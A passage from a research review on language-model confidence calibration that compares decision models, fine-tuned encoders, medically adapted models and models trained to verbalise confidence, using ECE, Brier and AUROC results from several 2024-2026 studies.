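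The study mainly compared them with decision models, a product type that several developers launched in September and October 2026. A decision model receives a question with a closed list of answers and returns a probability for each. The study included Jev from TypeSafe AI; OpenAI Decisions, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna; and Strands Decider 2B, an open model that adds a small trained adapter to Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B-Base. The researchers also took token probabilities from two general-purpose models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-4B. They did not train any of these models on the ten datasets.

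| Model | ECE | ECE after recalibration | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.098 | 0.047 | 0.286 | 0.270 |
| OpenAI Decisions | 0.090 | 0.041 | 0.280 | 0.265 |
| Strands Decider 2B | 0.088 | 0.037 | 0.301 | 0.292 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.104 | 0.058 | 0.403 | 0.379 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.309 | 0.301 |
| tabularis.ai encoder, same dataset | 0.129 | 0.047 | 0.305 | 0.272 |
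| XLM-EMO, same dataset | 0.134 | 0.052 | 0.308 | 0.267 |
| tabularis.ai encoder, other datasets | 0.226 | 0.059 | 0.527 | 0.440 |
| XLM-EMO, other datasets | 0.195 | 0.059 | 0.443 | 0.372 |

"Same dataset" means the encoder was trained on other posts from the dataset used to test it. The Brier score here adds up the squared errors for all four emotions, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and isn't comparable with the scores for RTL.lu. XLM-EMO's figures cover eight datasets because its earlier training included the other two.

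Before recalibration, the results are evidence against the claim that narrow fine-tuning makes confidence more trustworthy. The encoders had a higher ECE than all three decision models, even on the datasets the encoders had trained on, and the 95% intervals for these differences exclude zero. Both general-purpose Qwen models also had a lower ECE than the encoders, although the researchers didn't test those differences. Brier scores didn't differ significantly between the decision models and the encoders, because the encoders' greater accuracy offset their worse calibration.

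The encoders' training may explain much of their overconfidence. The researchers trained them for up to 20 passes on as few as 1,305 posts and kept the version that classified a validation set best. They did not consider confidence when choosing, so the version they kept could be overconfident. The Ministral models, by contrast, were trained for one pass through 57,185 cases.

Temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by a constant, removed most of the miscalibration. The best divisor for the encoders averaged 2.8, which would lower a 99% confidence on a two-way question to 84%. For Jev and OpenAI Decisions it was about 1.4, which would lower the same 99% to 96%. After this correction, there was no detectable difference in ECE between the decision models and the encoders on the datasets the encoders had trained on. Strands Decider 2B had a significantly worse Brier score than both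 encoders.

The corrected figures apply only to users who have labelled posts, because Piccolo and colleagues fitted the temperature on half of each test set and measured calibration on the other half. Without labels, a user would have to use the decision models uncorrected and couldn't fine-tune an encoder on the target data.

The study also shows that training on a dataset's labels can teach a model that dataset's conventions. In GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts, the label "joy" covers many finer positive emotions. Jev put 475 of the 2,034 "joy" posts under anger or sadness, while the encoder trained on that dataset put 166 there. The fine-tuned encoders beat the leading untuned systems on GoEmotions by 17 to 22 points of macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each emotion equal weight. But on BRIGHTER, a German dataset with only 1,388 training posts, they scored 13 to 16 points lower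 than the untuned systems. Averaged over all the datasets, the two approaches were about one point apart.

This comparison has the same gap as the one on RTL.lu. Piccolo and colleagues couldn't calculate the calibration of GPT-6 Luna, the strongest general-purpose model in the study, because its interface gives no probabilities for the answers the model didn't choose. OpenAI Decisions runs on the same model and was well calibrated by comparison, but its method for producing probabilities is not public. Some of the models may also have seen the public test posts during training. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) raises this concern about Jev, whose training data are not public.

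The answer also depends on which general-purpose model the fine-tuned model is compared with. On the voice-assistant requests that Ganesh and colleagues used, ECE was 0.768 for Hugging Face's SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct and 0.066 for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Almost any competent fine-tuned model would be better calibrated than SmolLM2, but it would be hard to improve on Qwen2.5's calibration.

### Calibration outside the training data

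This kind of calibration may not carry over to other data. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) found that fine-tuned versions of Google's BERT and Facebook's RoBERTa were reasonably well calibrated on new examples from the datasets used to fine-tune them, but less so on data from other sources.

The emotion study shows the same pattern with newer encoders. An encoder's ECE rose from about 0.13 to 0.195 or 0.226 on posts from a dataset it hadn't been trained on, even though the four emotions were the same. Fitting a temperature on the encoder's own dataset lowered this only to 0.10 for XLM-EMO and 0.12 for the tabularis.ai encoder, still slightly higher than the decision models' uncorrected ECE. A company that downloads an emotion classifier trained on another company's posts therefore can't assume that the classifier's confidence is reliable.

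*Joint or Per-Option?* (Stekel, 2026) reports a less clear-cut result for his six Crivo encoders, which have 17 million to 1 billion parameters. They were trained on hundreds of tasks, so the result is evidence about familiar and unfamiliar data rather than about single-task models. Stekel tested them on 22 text classification datasets. The training data included material from the sources of 18 of these, and the other four were new to the models.

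| Model | ECE, all 22 datasets | ECE, four new datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Crivo-17M | 0.029 | 0.061 |
| Crivo-32M | 0.022 | 0.013 |
| Crivo-68M | 0.040 | 0.087 |
| Crivo-150M | 0.086 | 0.161 |
| Crivo-400M | 0.059 | 0.066 |
| Crivo-1B | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Qwen3-0.6B (Alibaba) | 0.257 | 0.084 |
| Gemma-3-1B (Google) | 0.363 | 0.386 |

Across all 22 datasets, every Crivo model had a lower ECE than both general-purpose models. On the four new datasets, however, Qwen3-0.6B had a lower ECE than two of the six Crivo models. Much of this change came from Qwen3-0.6B, whose ECE was far lower on these four datasets. Two of the Crivo models also improved slightly. Four datasets are too few to say how much of the Crivo models' advantage depended on familiar data.

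A larger set of unfamiliar tasks gives stronger evidence of overconfidence. On 145 tasks from the System1-Arena benchmark, the Crivo models were right between 41% and 50% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Yet their Brier scores, from 0.621 to 0.658, were no better than the 0.619 of a program that gives every option the same probability. By this measure, the models' overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of their higher accuracy.

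Longer training can widen the gap in calibration between familiar and unfamiliar tasks. In a separate experiment, Stekel trained 32-million-parameter models on 150,000 questions for either one pass or slightly more than three. The extra passes cut ECE from 0.123 to 0.040 on benchmarks that largely shared their sources with the training data. On a sample from System1-Arena, accuracy rose from 40.6% to 42.4%, but the Brier score worsened from 0.612 to 0.672. A developer who checked calibration only on familiar benchmarks would probably have chosen the longer training.

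### How many labelled examples are enough?

Khan and Misri also trained Laya on different numbers of correctly labelled messages. More messages made it more accurate but didn't steadily improve its calibration:

| Training messages | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 143 | 74.3% | 6.7% |
| 281 | 74.6% | 9.6% |
| 564 | 79.8% | 4.1% |
| 987 | 82.7% | 5.2% |
| 1,413 | 84.8% | 6.2% |
| 2,108 | 87.0% | 6.1% |
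| 2,818 | 86.9% | 7.0% |

Most of the differences in ECE could be due to chance, since four of the seven sizes had a single run and the test had only 1,065 messages. The model was overconfident by about 5 points with the smallest set and 7 with the largest. These figures may be better than plain fine-tuning would give, because Laya's training program uses a loss designed to improve calibration and adjusts the model's confidence afterwards.

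The number of passes mattered much more. Training on the 143 messages for 54 passes instead of 4 raised ECE from 6.7% to 20.6%. With 564 messages and 20 passes, ECE rose from 5.3% to 13.1%. Accuracy improved by 1.9 points in both cases, which could be due to chance.

Training on the task isn't enough to ensure good calibration, either. Khan and Misri trained a much simpler classifier on the same messages, using only the frequencies of words and short character sequences. With all 2,818 messages, its accuracy was 85.9%, close to Laya's, but its ECE was 15.9%, more than twice Laya's.

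All the test messages came from the same generator as the training messages, so the study doesn't show how many examples a model needs for real customer messages.

### If likes become less common

What the labels teach about base rates can also become wrong. Suppose a model fine-tuned on RTL.lu, where 61% of reactions are likes, gives a comment an 80% chance of a like. It then runs on another site, where readers like only 30% of comments. If liked comments on the two sites resemble each other, and disliked comments do too, the correct probability follows from the odds, which are the chance of a like divided by the chance of a dislike:

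new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

The model's 80% prediction corresponds to odds of 0.80 / 0.20 = 4. The base odds are 0.61 / 0.39 = 1.56 on RTL.lu and 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43 on the new site. The new odds are 4 × 0.43 / 1.56 = 1.10, or a probability of 52%. The model's prediction is therefore 28 points too high, although its ability to interpret the comments hasn't changed.

If someone knows the new base rate, the same formula corrects the model's confidence without further training. The formula doesn't help if readers' tastes change, because they then judge the same comment differently, and only new labels can show how. A general-purpose model wouldn't carry over the old site's base rate, but its predictions may not reflect the right one either, as the untuned Ministral models showed.

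Schwager and colleagues didn't test for changes of this kind. The readers in their test were new to the model but used the same site in the same years as those in the training data. The researchers consider reliable confidence on unfamiliar data the main open problem. The comments in their dataset date from March 2020 to May 2024, so they could train a model on the first three years and test it on the last to see whether the calibration lasts.

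## Are models adapted to a whole field, such as medicine, better calibrated?

A domain-adapted model may never see labelled examples of the task it later performs, so there is less reason to expect it to be well calibrated on that task than a task-tuned model. Learning more about the field can raise its accuracy, but its confidence may rise by as much or more.

The fairest test compares an adapted model with its parent, the model its developers started from, on the same questions. In a comparison with an unrelated general-purpose model, differences in size, age and training could also explain the result. In the two comparisons that come closest to the fairest test, one medical model was more overconfident than its general-purpose counterpart, while another was slightly better calibrated than its parent.

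### Llama 3.1 and its medical version

*Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of the same model fine-tuned for medicine. In the first task, the models chose the right definition of a medical term from five options. In the second, they decided whether a term in a patient's record was jargon that a layperson wouldn't understand.

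The general-purpose model was more accurate on both tasks. It got 76.1% of the 1,495 definitions right, compared with 74.1% for UltraMedical. On the 2,990 jargon questions, it got 58.8% right and UltraMedical got 53.1%. The gap on definitions could be due to chance, and it shrank to 0.3 points when Keng and Sun removed the instruction to act as a clinical assistant. The gap on jargon persisted with all five versions of the prompt.

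UltraMedical was also more overconfident than the general-purpose model. In reliability diagrams for both tasks, the general-purpose model stayed closer to the diagonal, while UltraMedical's accuracy fell short of its confidence in the high-confidence bins. UltraMedical's lower accuracy doesn't fully explain this, because it also assigned higher confidence to its wrong answers. On jargon questions that only one model got wrong, the average gap between the logits of the two options was 1.64 for the general-purpose model's mistakes and 3.04 for UltraMedical's, which correspond to confidence of 84% and 95%.

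UltraMedical's mistakes were also almost all false positives. Of the 368 jargon questions that it got wrong and the general-purpose model got right, 367 were cases where it labelled terms such as "elevated" and "vaccination" as jargon. The general-purpose model was wrong on 197 questions that UltraMedical got right, and in 196 of these it missed real jargon, such as "dressings" for a surgical wound. When the two models disagreed, UltraMedical answered "jargon" in 563 of 565 cases and was right in 35% of those 563.

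The answer key makes this bias harder to judge. All the terms came from a collection in which medical experts had marked them as difficult for people with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun reclassified a term as non-jargon if a program rated its medical definition as similar to an everyday dictionary definition. The 367 false positives are therefore all terms that an expert had originally marked as difficult, and some may be errors in the answer key. The definition task doesn't have this problem, and UltraMedical was overconfident there too.

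### Two components that favour "jargon"

Keng and Sun then looked for the source of the bias inside the models. A Llama model's final logits are a sum of contributions from its attention heads, which move information between words, and its feed-forward blocks, which process each word separately:

logits = Σⱼ wⱼ × (contribution of component j)

Each weight wⱼ is normally 1. The researchers measured how accurate each of the 1,056 components would be if it alone determined the answer, and ranked the components in each model by that accuracy.

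The two models' component rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.72 for definitions and 0.59 for jargon, where 1 means the same order. Removing each model's 20 highest-ranked components reduced its accuracy on the definition task to chance. Removing the components that ranked highest in the other model had nearly the same effect. Medical fine-tuning therefore seems to have left knowledge of the terms in the same components but changed how strongly those components affect the answer.

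In a further experiment, Keng and Sun adjusted only the weights wⱼ, using 1,200 training questions about jargon. UltraMedical's accuracy on new questions rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, while the general-purpose model's fell from 58.8% to 57.8%. In UltraMedical, the adjustment reduced the weights of two components in the later layers that favoured the answer "jargon" nearly to zero. In the general-purpose model, their weights fell only to 0.27 and 0.39. Both components were among the most accurate on the definition task, so fine-tuning seems to have amplified a useful signal too much for the jargon task.

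This analysis explains the bias towards "jargon" better than it explains miscalibration in general. The researchers report how the new weights affected accuracy, but not how they affected calibration. Their method also measures only what a component adds directly to the output, not its influence on later components.

The study covers only one pair of models and two narrow tasks. UltraMedical's overconfidence could come from its particular training data or procedure rather than from medical adaptation in general. Keng and Sun tried to train a controlled version, but the models weren't reliable enough to use.

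UltraMedical's lower accuracy may not be typical of newer medical models either. *Medmarks* (2026) evaluated six recent ones, including three from Google's MedGemma family, and found them more accurate than their general-purpose counterparts on most of its health datasets. Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration, but it removes one common cause of overconfidence.

### BioMistral and its parent

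Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues (2024) report the opposite result in *BioMistral*, for a model adapted differently. They continued pretraining Mistral 7B Instruct on research articles from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, and compared the adapted model with the original on ten medical question-answering tasks, using the token probabilities of the answer letters as confidence.

When the questions were translated into seven languages, BioMistral had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than its parent model in six of them, by 1.4 to 3.3 percentage points. In Chinese, its ECE was 1.6 points higher. The average ECE across the seven languages was 15.2% for BioMistral and 17.2% for its parent. Labrak and colleagues also report an improvement in English. The two models had similar accuracy on the translated questions, so the improvement on those questions probably came from changes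 in confidence.

This gain is small, and the results in the six languages aren't independent because the questions are the same. Some other medical models in the test had a much lower ECE, such as MedAlpaca 7B with 4% to 8%. But they are based on Meta's LLaMA models, and the researchers suggest that the difference comes from those models, not from medical training.

How researchers calculate token probability can also reverse the result of such a comparison. In *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule*, Rasmussen and Qin (2026) asked BioMistral and a newer general-purpose model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, to classify 2,000 sentences from medical abstracts as background, objective, methods, results or conclusions. They scored each label, which has three to five tokens, by either adding up or averaging its tokens' log probabilities, then converted the five scores into probabilities. The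 table shows averages over two prompts and three levels of numerical precision.

| Model | Accuracy, summed | ECE, summed | ECE, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 66.8% | 0.097 | 0.290 |
| Mistral Instruct v0.3 | 68.1% | 0.237 | 0.096 |

The medical model is much better calibrated with summed scores, but the general-purpose model is better by an even larger margin with averaged scores, although the accuracy of both hardly changes. The models' ranking on Brier score and log loss reverses in the same way.

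Averaging reverses the ranking because it lowers confidence. Suppose only two labels are possible, each has four tokens, and one is 81 times as probable as the other. With summed scores, the model's confidence is 81/82, or 99%. Averaging takes the fourth root of each probability, which reduces the ratio to 3 to 1 and the confidence to 75%. Averaging corrects much of the general-purpose model's overconfidence but makes BioMistral underconfident.

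Summed scores are arguably a better measure of what the model believes, since they give its actual probabilities for the five labels. BioMistral's advantage on that measure is still weak evidence that medical adaptation improves calibration. Rasmussen and Qin selected the two prompts by testing candidates on BioMistral, and chose one of them for its good calibration. They also ran the general-purpose model without the chat format it normally uses. BioMistral was trained from an older version of Mistral Instruct, so the two models differ in more than medical training.

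Most of the difference was also easy to remove. After temperature scaling of the summed scores, both models had an average ECE of about 0.08 on a separate sample of 200 sentences. The averaged scores were not recalibrated, so it is unclear whether the reversal would remain if they were.

### Medical images

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, tested models that accept images on 1,179 closed-ended medical questions from three datasets. They asked each model to state its confidence, first directly and then by giving several guesses with a probability for each:

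| Model | Type | ECE, asked directly | AUROC, asked directly | ECE, several guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | Medical | 44.3% | 0.495 | 42.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | General-purpose | 32.7% | 0.564 | 32.8% |
| Molmo | General-purpose | 27.7% | 0.519 | 39.7% |
| MedVLM-R1 | Medical | 25.6% | 0.496 | 19.6% |

Du and colleagues compare LLaVA-Med with Molmo, whose ECEs differ by 17 points, and suggest that supervised fine-tuning on a field's data may harm calibration. But the two models come from different developers and differ in much more than medical training. LLaVA-NeXT is a closer match for LLaVA-Med, because it belongs to the same family and also builds on a Mistral 7B model. The ECE gap between those two is 12 points, and some of it could be because LLaVA-NeXT is a later generation.

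MedVLM-R1 had the lowest average ECE of the four models with either prompt, so it is a counterexample to any general rule about medical models. Its developers trained it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, but the comparison doesn't show whether this training, the base model or something else explains its lower ECE.

The difference in calibration also depended on the prompt. Molmo's ECE was 17 points lower than LLaVA-Med's when the researchers asked for confidence directly, but only 3 points lower when they asked for several guesses. The tabulated results leave out accuracy, so they don't show whether LLaVA-Med was more confident than the others or just wrong more often.

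None of the four models would have helped a doctor decide which answers to check. With the direct question, their AUROCs were between 0.49 and 0.57, close to chance.

### True or false medical statements

Medical models did better in Li, Wang and colleagues' *Fact or Guesswork?* (2025), which tested simple factual knowledge. The researchers turned facts from the Unified Medical Language System, a large database of medical terms and relationships, into statements such as "codeine hydrochloride is a contraindicated drug for deep vein thrombosis". For each true statement, they created three false ones by swapping in another term of the same type. They plotted the probability each model gave to "true" against the share of statements that were true.

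The medical model MeLLaMA-13B was close to perfectly calibrated at probabilities of 50% and above, but overconfident below that. Meditron-7B, also a medical model, was overconfident between 40% and 80%. Small general-purpose models from the Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Phi families were erratic, overconfident in some ranges and underconfident in others. Li and colleagues conclude that the medical models were better calibrated than the general-purpose ones, but still not well calibrated.

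The medical models were also more accurate, at 82% and 83%, compared with averages of 59% to 71% for the four families of open general-purpose models. Three quarters of the statements were false, so always answering "false" would have been right 75% of the time. All four general-purpose families averaged below that, which makes them a weak comparison.

Model size and origin could also explain part of the difference. MeLLaMA has 13 billion parameters, while the general-purpose models with published curves in the main comparison have between 3 and 8 billion. Both medical models derive from Meta's Llama 2. Li and colleagues didn't test Llama 2 itself, so their results can't show how medical training changed its calibration.

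Noise may have made the curves look more erratic than they should. The dataset has 3,000 statements, but the detailed accuracy figures match a test of 100 true statements and 300 false ones. If the curves come from the same 400 statements, each of their 20 bins contains 20 statements on average. With so few per bin, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically miss the diagonal by about 9 percentage points in the middle of the scale. The researchers didn't calculate ECE, so the size of MeLLaMA's advantage is unclear.

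### Locating the source of a seizure

The epilepsy study by Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, used a task closer to medical practice. Eight models read 1,269 short descriptions of seizures and estimated how likely it was that the seizures started in each of seven brain regions. The correct region was known because the patients' seizures stopped after surgeons removed it.

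Six of the models were general-purpose, including GPT-4, Mixtral-8×7B and Llama-3 70B. The two medical models, OpenBioLLM-70B and Med42-70B, were fine-tuned versions of Llama-3 70B. Dani and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score and tried five styles of prompt, some with worked examples or instructions to reason step by step.

GPT-4 was the best calibrated, even with a plain prompt. Med42 was better calibrated than OpenBioLLM but less accurate. When the researchers combined five responses to each question, Med42's F1 score, an accuracy measure that counts both missed and false identifications, was 47.6%, compared with 53.1% for OpenBioLLM. A Brier score normally improves with accuracy, so Med42's advantage must come from its probabilities.

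Two medical models adapted from the same base model can therefore differ in calibration, so knowing that a model is medical isn't enough to predict how well calibrated it is. GPT-4's better calibration is less informative about the effect of adaptation because GPT-4 is a different model. Comparing the two medical models with their base model, Llama-3 70B, would be a much better test, but the discussion of calibration doesn't include that comparison.

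Formatting may also have affected the scores. Dani and colleagues report that some medical models didn't reliably follow instructions, and that missing or unclear probabilities were counted as zero. Better prompts improved calibration for all the models, so a hospital could get some improvement from a better prompt before changing its model.

The benefits of adaptation can be uneven even within medicine. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that OpenBioLLM-70B did well in some areas, such as biomedical engineering, but poorly in cardiology and infectious disease. At around 8 billion parameters, medical models tended to be more accurate than general-purpose ones, but at 70 billion, the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than OpenBioLLM-70B. The study also found that a model could be among the best at separating right answers from wrong ones and still be among the worst calibrated.

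### Does the method of adaptation matter more than the field?

Differences in training method could explain part of this disagreement. BioMistral was pretrained further on ordinary text, where the model keeps seeing new material and log loss penalizes misplaced confidence. UltraMedical and LLaVA-Med were instead fine-tuned, which can inflate confidence if a model trains repeatedly on examples it has already learned.

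This is only a hypothesis, because none of these studies compared methods using the same parent model and field. Meditron-7B also fits it badly, because its developers relied on continued pretraining too, yet the model was overconfident over much of the scale.

Specialised medical models can be well calibrated when they are trained on the exact task. *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) compared small BERT classifiers with general-purpose models at detecting errors in radiology reports. Classifiers with at least six layers had an ECE of 0.027 to 0.033, compared with 0.085 for Qwen3-32B, 0.137 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.185 for Gemma-3-27B. A four-layer classifier had an ECE of 0.165, worse than all but Gemma-3-27B. The study calls the classifiers domain-specific, but they make only this one decision, so the result is evidence for training on a task, not for adapting a model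 to medicine as a whole.

All of these comparisons come from medicine, so they are weak evidence about models adapted to law, finance or programming. The calibration results also don't include the frontier general-purpose models of 2026, and general-purpose models differ so widely in calibration that a medical model could be better calibrated than one of them and worse than another.

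## Can a model be trained to state its confidence, and does this carry over to new domains?

Training a model to state its confidence can bring that confidence close to its accuracy on new questions of the kind it trained on. The training is less reliable in other domains. The model's stated confidence usually still separates right answers from wrong ones better than it did before training, but it may be too high or too low overall for the new questions.

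Fine-tuning on answers alone changes confidence only as a by-product. Training confidence directly requires target confidence levels, which question sets don't include. In an early approach, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) gave every question in a subtask the same target. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, by Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, sets a separate target for each question. It also tests whether the training carries over to new subjects and to a second way of expressing confidence. Earlier work usually lacked one of these tests. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), for example, studied only one way of expressing confidence.

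### From ten sampled answers to one number

Steyvers and colleagues built their training examples in four steps:

1. The model answers each question ten times, with some randomness. If eight of the ten answers agree, the agreement is 80%.
2. The researchers collect all the questions with 80% agreement and check how often the most frequent answer is right. On MMLU-Pro, it might be right only 35% of the time.
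3. They use this accuracy as the target confidence, after adding a random amount of up to 5 points in either direction.
4. They fine-tune the model to give its own most frequent answer followed by the target confidence, such as "The answer is C and my confidence score is 0.37".

The answer in each training example may be wrong. The researchers use the answer key only to measure how often answers with a given level of agreement are correct, so there is no reason to expect the training to make the model more accurate. After training, the model needs one response instead of ten to give an answer and a confidence.

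The second step greatly improves calibration. When the researchers skipped it and trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini to report its raw agreement, expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.23 and 0.40 on questions of the kind used in training. With the step, ECE was between 0.04 and 0.08. AUROC hardly changed, so raw agreement ranks the answers about as well but is overconfident.

The random amounts made no measurable difference to ECE or AUROC, but they reduced the clustering of confidence on a few values. On TriviaQA, the model used 81 different confidence values when trained with them and 12 when trained without them.

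GPT-4.1-mini was fine-tuned on the same examples ten times. In ordinary fine-tuning, this much repetition could push confidence towards 100%. The model didn't become overconfident here, probably because the targets it would memorise were numbers such as 0.37.

### Why the error on GSM8K started at 0.75

The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's results before and after training. For each of the first three rows, the researchers trained a separate model on other questions from the same set. For the last three, they trained one model on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA together. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and MetaMedQA consists of clinical questions.

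| Test questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 30% | 33% | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K | 21% | 21% | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA | 49% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| TruthfulQA (new) | 81% | 78% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA (new) | 69% | 68% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
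| LegalBench (new) | 58% | 62% | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

An accuracy of 21% is surprisingly low for school mathematics, and the way the researchers chose the questions explains much of it. The model's ten answers to a question often agreed completely, so the researchers removed many of those questions to spread agreement more evenly. The model usually got the removed questions right, so removing them cut the accuracy of its most frequent answer on GSM8K from 46% to 23%. The model also had to reply with a bare integer, so it couldn't write out its working, which probably lowered its accuracy further.

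If all of the original calibration error on GSM8K was overconfidence, the model's average confidence was 96%. With the same confidence on the full set of questions, its error would have been about 0.50 instead of 0.75. The improvement is therefore large partly because the untrained model was bound to have a high error on this test set.

Learning to say "21%" every time would also have given the model a very low ECE on GSM8K, but it would have left AUROC at 0.50. AUROC rose to 0.76, so the model learned more than to state a constant confidence.

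### Lower confidence on law, medicine and misconceptions

In the three new domains, AUROC rose by 0.04 to 0.06, compared with 0.08 to 0.23 in the training domains. ECE fell on the medical and legal questions but rose on TruthfulQA. Steyvers and colleagues found the same pattern in Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, with larger improvements. Its ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.09 on medicine and from 0.34 to 0.08 on law, but rose from 0.08 to 0.18 on TruthfulQA.

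The most likely explanation for the TruthfulQA result is that the models became underconfident. GPT-4.1-mini was right on only about a third of the questions in the combined training set, so its confidence targets also averaged about a third. Training on such targets tends to make a model state low confidence. This improves calibration where the model used to be overconfident, as in law and medicine, but worsens it on a test where the model is right 80% of the time and was already fairly well calibrated. Llama's figures support this explanation. It got 82% of the TruthfulQA questions right after training, so overconfidence could produce an ECE of 0.18 only if the model had stated close to 100% confidence on nearly every question.

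Some of the apparent transfer to medicine and law may therefore be a general drop in confidence. A uniform drop can't explain the gains in AUROC, but those gains are small.

Training on one question set and testing on another shows how much the choice of training questions matters. These are GPT-4.1-mini's results:

| Trained on | Tested on | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
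| GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| TriviaQA | GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GSM8K | TriviaQA | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

ECE fell in all six cases, but trivia was the least useful training set for the other two datasets. Training on it also reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 21% to 6%. If the remaining calibration error was all overconfidence, the trivia-trained model's average confidence was 44% on GSM8K and 46% on MMLU-Pro, close to its 50% accuracy on trivia. It may have learned a confidence level that suited trivia and applied it to harder questions. This can't fully explain the results, because the model trained on GSM8K didn't apply a confidence of around 21% to trivia. Its accuracy there was 51% and its ECE was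 0.10, so its average confidence was at least 41%.

### Rating one answer and comparing two questions

Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to compare two questions and choose the one they were more likely to answer correctly. The target was the question whose ten sampled answers agreed more with each other. If a model used the same internal estimate to rate one answer and to compare two questions, training on either task should help with the other.

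After training only on comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE in the three new domains was unchanged on average, and its AUROC was no better. The ECE result isn't surprising, since comparison training contains no confidence values, but the AUROC result is more surprising because the model had practised ranking. Training on ratings didn't help with comparisons either, and the model became slightly worse at choosing the question with the higher agreement.

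Compared with training on ratings alone, training on both ratings and comparisons lowered average ECE in the new domains by 0.04 and raised AUROC by 0.03. ECE fell from 0.18 to 0.15 on medicine, from 0.20 to 0.15 on law and from 0.18 to 0.13 on TruthfulQA, though TruthfulQA's ECE was 0.10 before any training. Part of the benefit may come from the extra data, since the comparisons also gave the model more training examples. Llama's ratings improved with training on both tasks, but its comparisons were worse than after training on comparisons alone.

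A developer therefore can't assume that training a model to state its confidence as a percentage will also help it decide which questions are doubtful enough to pass to a person.

### Training on confidence alone

Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, trained models only on GSM8K and tested whether the benefit extended to harder mathematics (MATH-500) and school science (ARC-Challenge). The models wrote out their reasoning, gave an answer and then stated a confidence in multiples of ten. The target confidence was the share of ten sampled answers that were correct. The training loss covered only the confidence, so training did not directly reward better reasoning or answers.

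| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 68.7% | 71.3% | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 41.2% | 56.6% | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC-Challenge | 65.4% | 69.5% | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 67.9% | 69.6% | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
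| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH-500 | 55.0% | 56.4% | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ARC-Challenge | 52.1% | 56.8% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Both models improved on both unfamiliar tests, but not always in the same way. On MATH-500, about half of Llama's drop in ECE matches its 15-point rise in accuracy. Qwen's ECE fell with little change in accuracy, and its AUROC didn't improve, so its confidence came closer to its accuracy but didn't better distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Before this training, the 3-billion-parameter Llama got 69% of GSM8K right, compared with GPT-4.1-mini's 46% on the full set in the other study. This makes it more likely that GPT-4.1-mini scored lower because it wasn't allowed to write out its working.

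The training also changed how Llama reasoned. It gave longer answers when its confidence was low and checked its own work in about 20% of responses, up from less than 1.5%. Jang and colleagues tested whether the effects of training depended on accurate targets by replacing them with random ones. ECE on GSM8K was then roughly 0.11, about 0.05 higher than with accurate targets but still about half the original 0.21. About two thirds of the reduction therefore didn't require targets that matched the questions. Most of the added length did require matching targets, since training on random ones made responses only slightly longer.

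The order of the response matters too. When the model had to state its confidence before reasoning, its accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. The drop was largest when the researchers didn't penalize the model for departing from its original way of answering.

### Reasoning tasks and retrieval tasks

GSM8K, MATH-500 and ARC-Challenge all require reasoning. *Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that this kind of similarity determines whether confidence training transfers. It divides tasks into two families, one centred on reasoning and the other on retrieving or copying information. Training transferred within each family, but training on retrieval tasks didn't transfer to reasoning tasks, and training across families made both calibration and accuracy worse.

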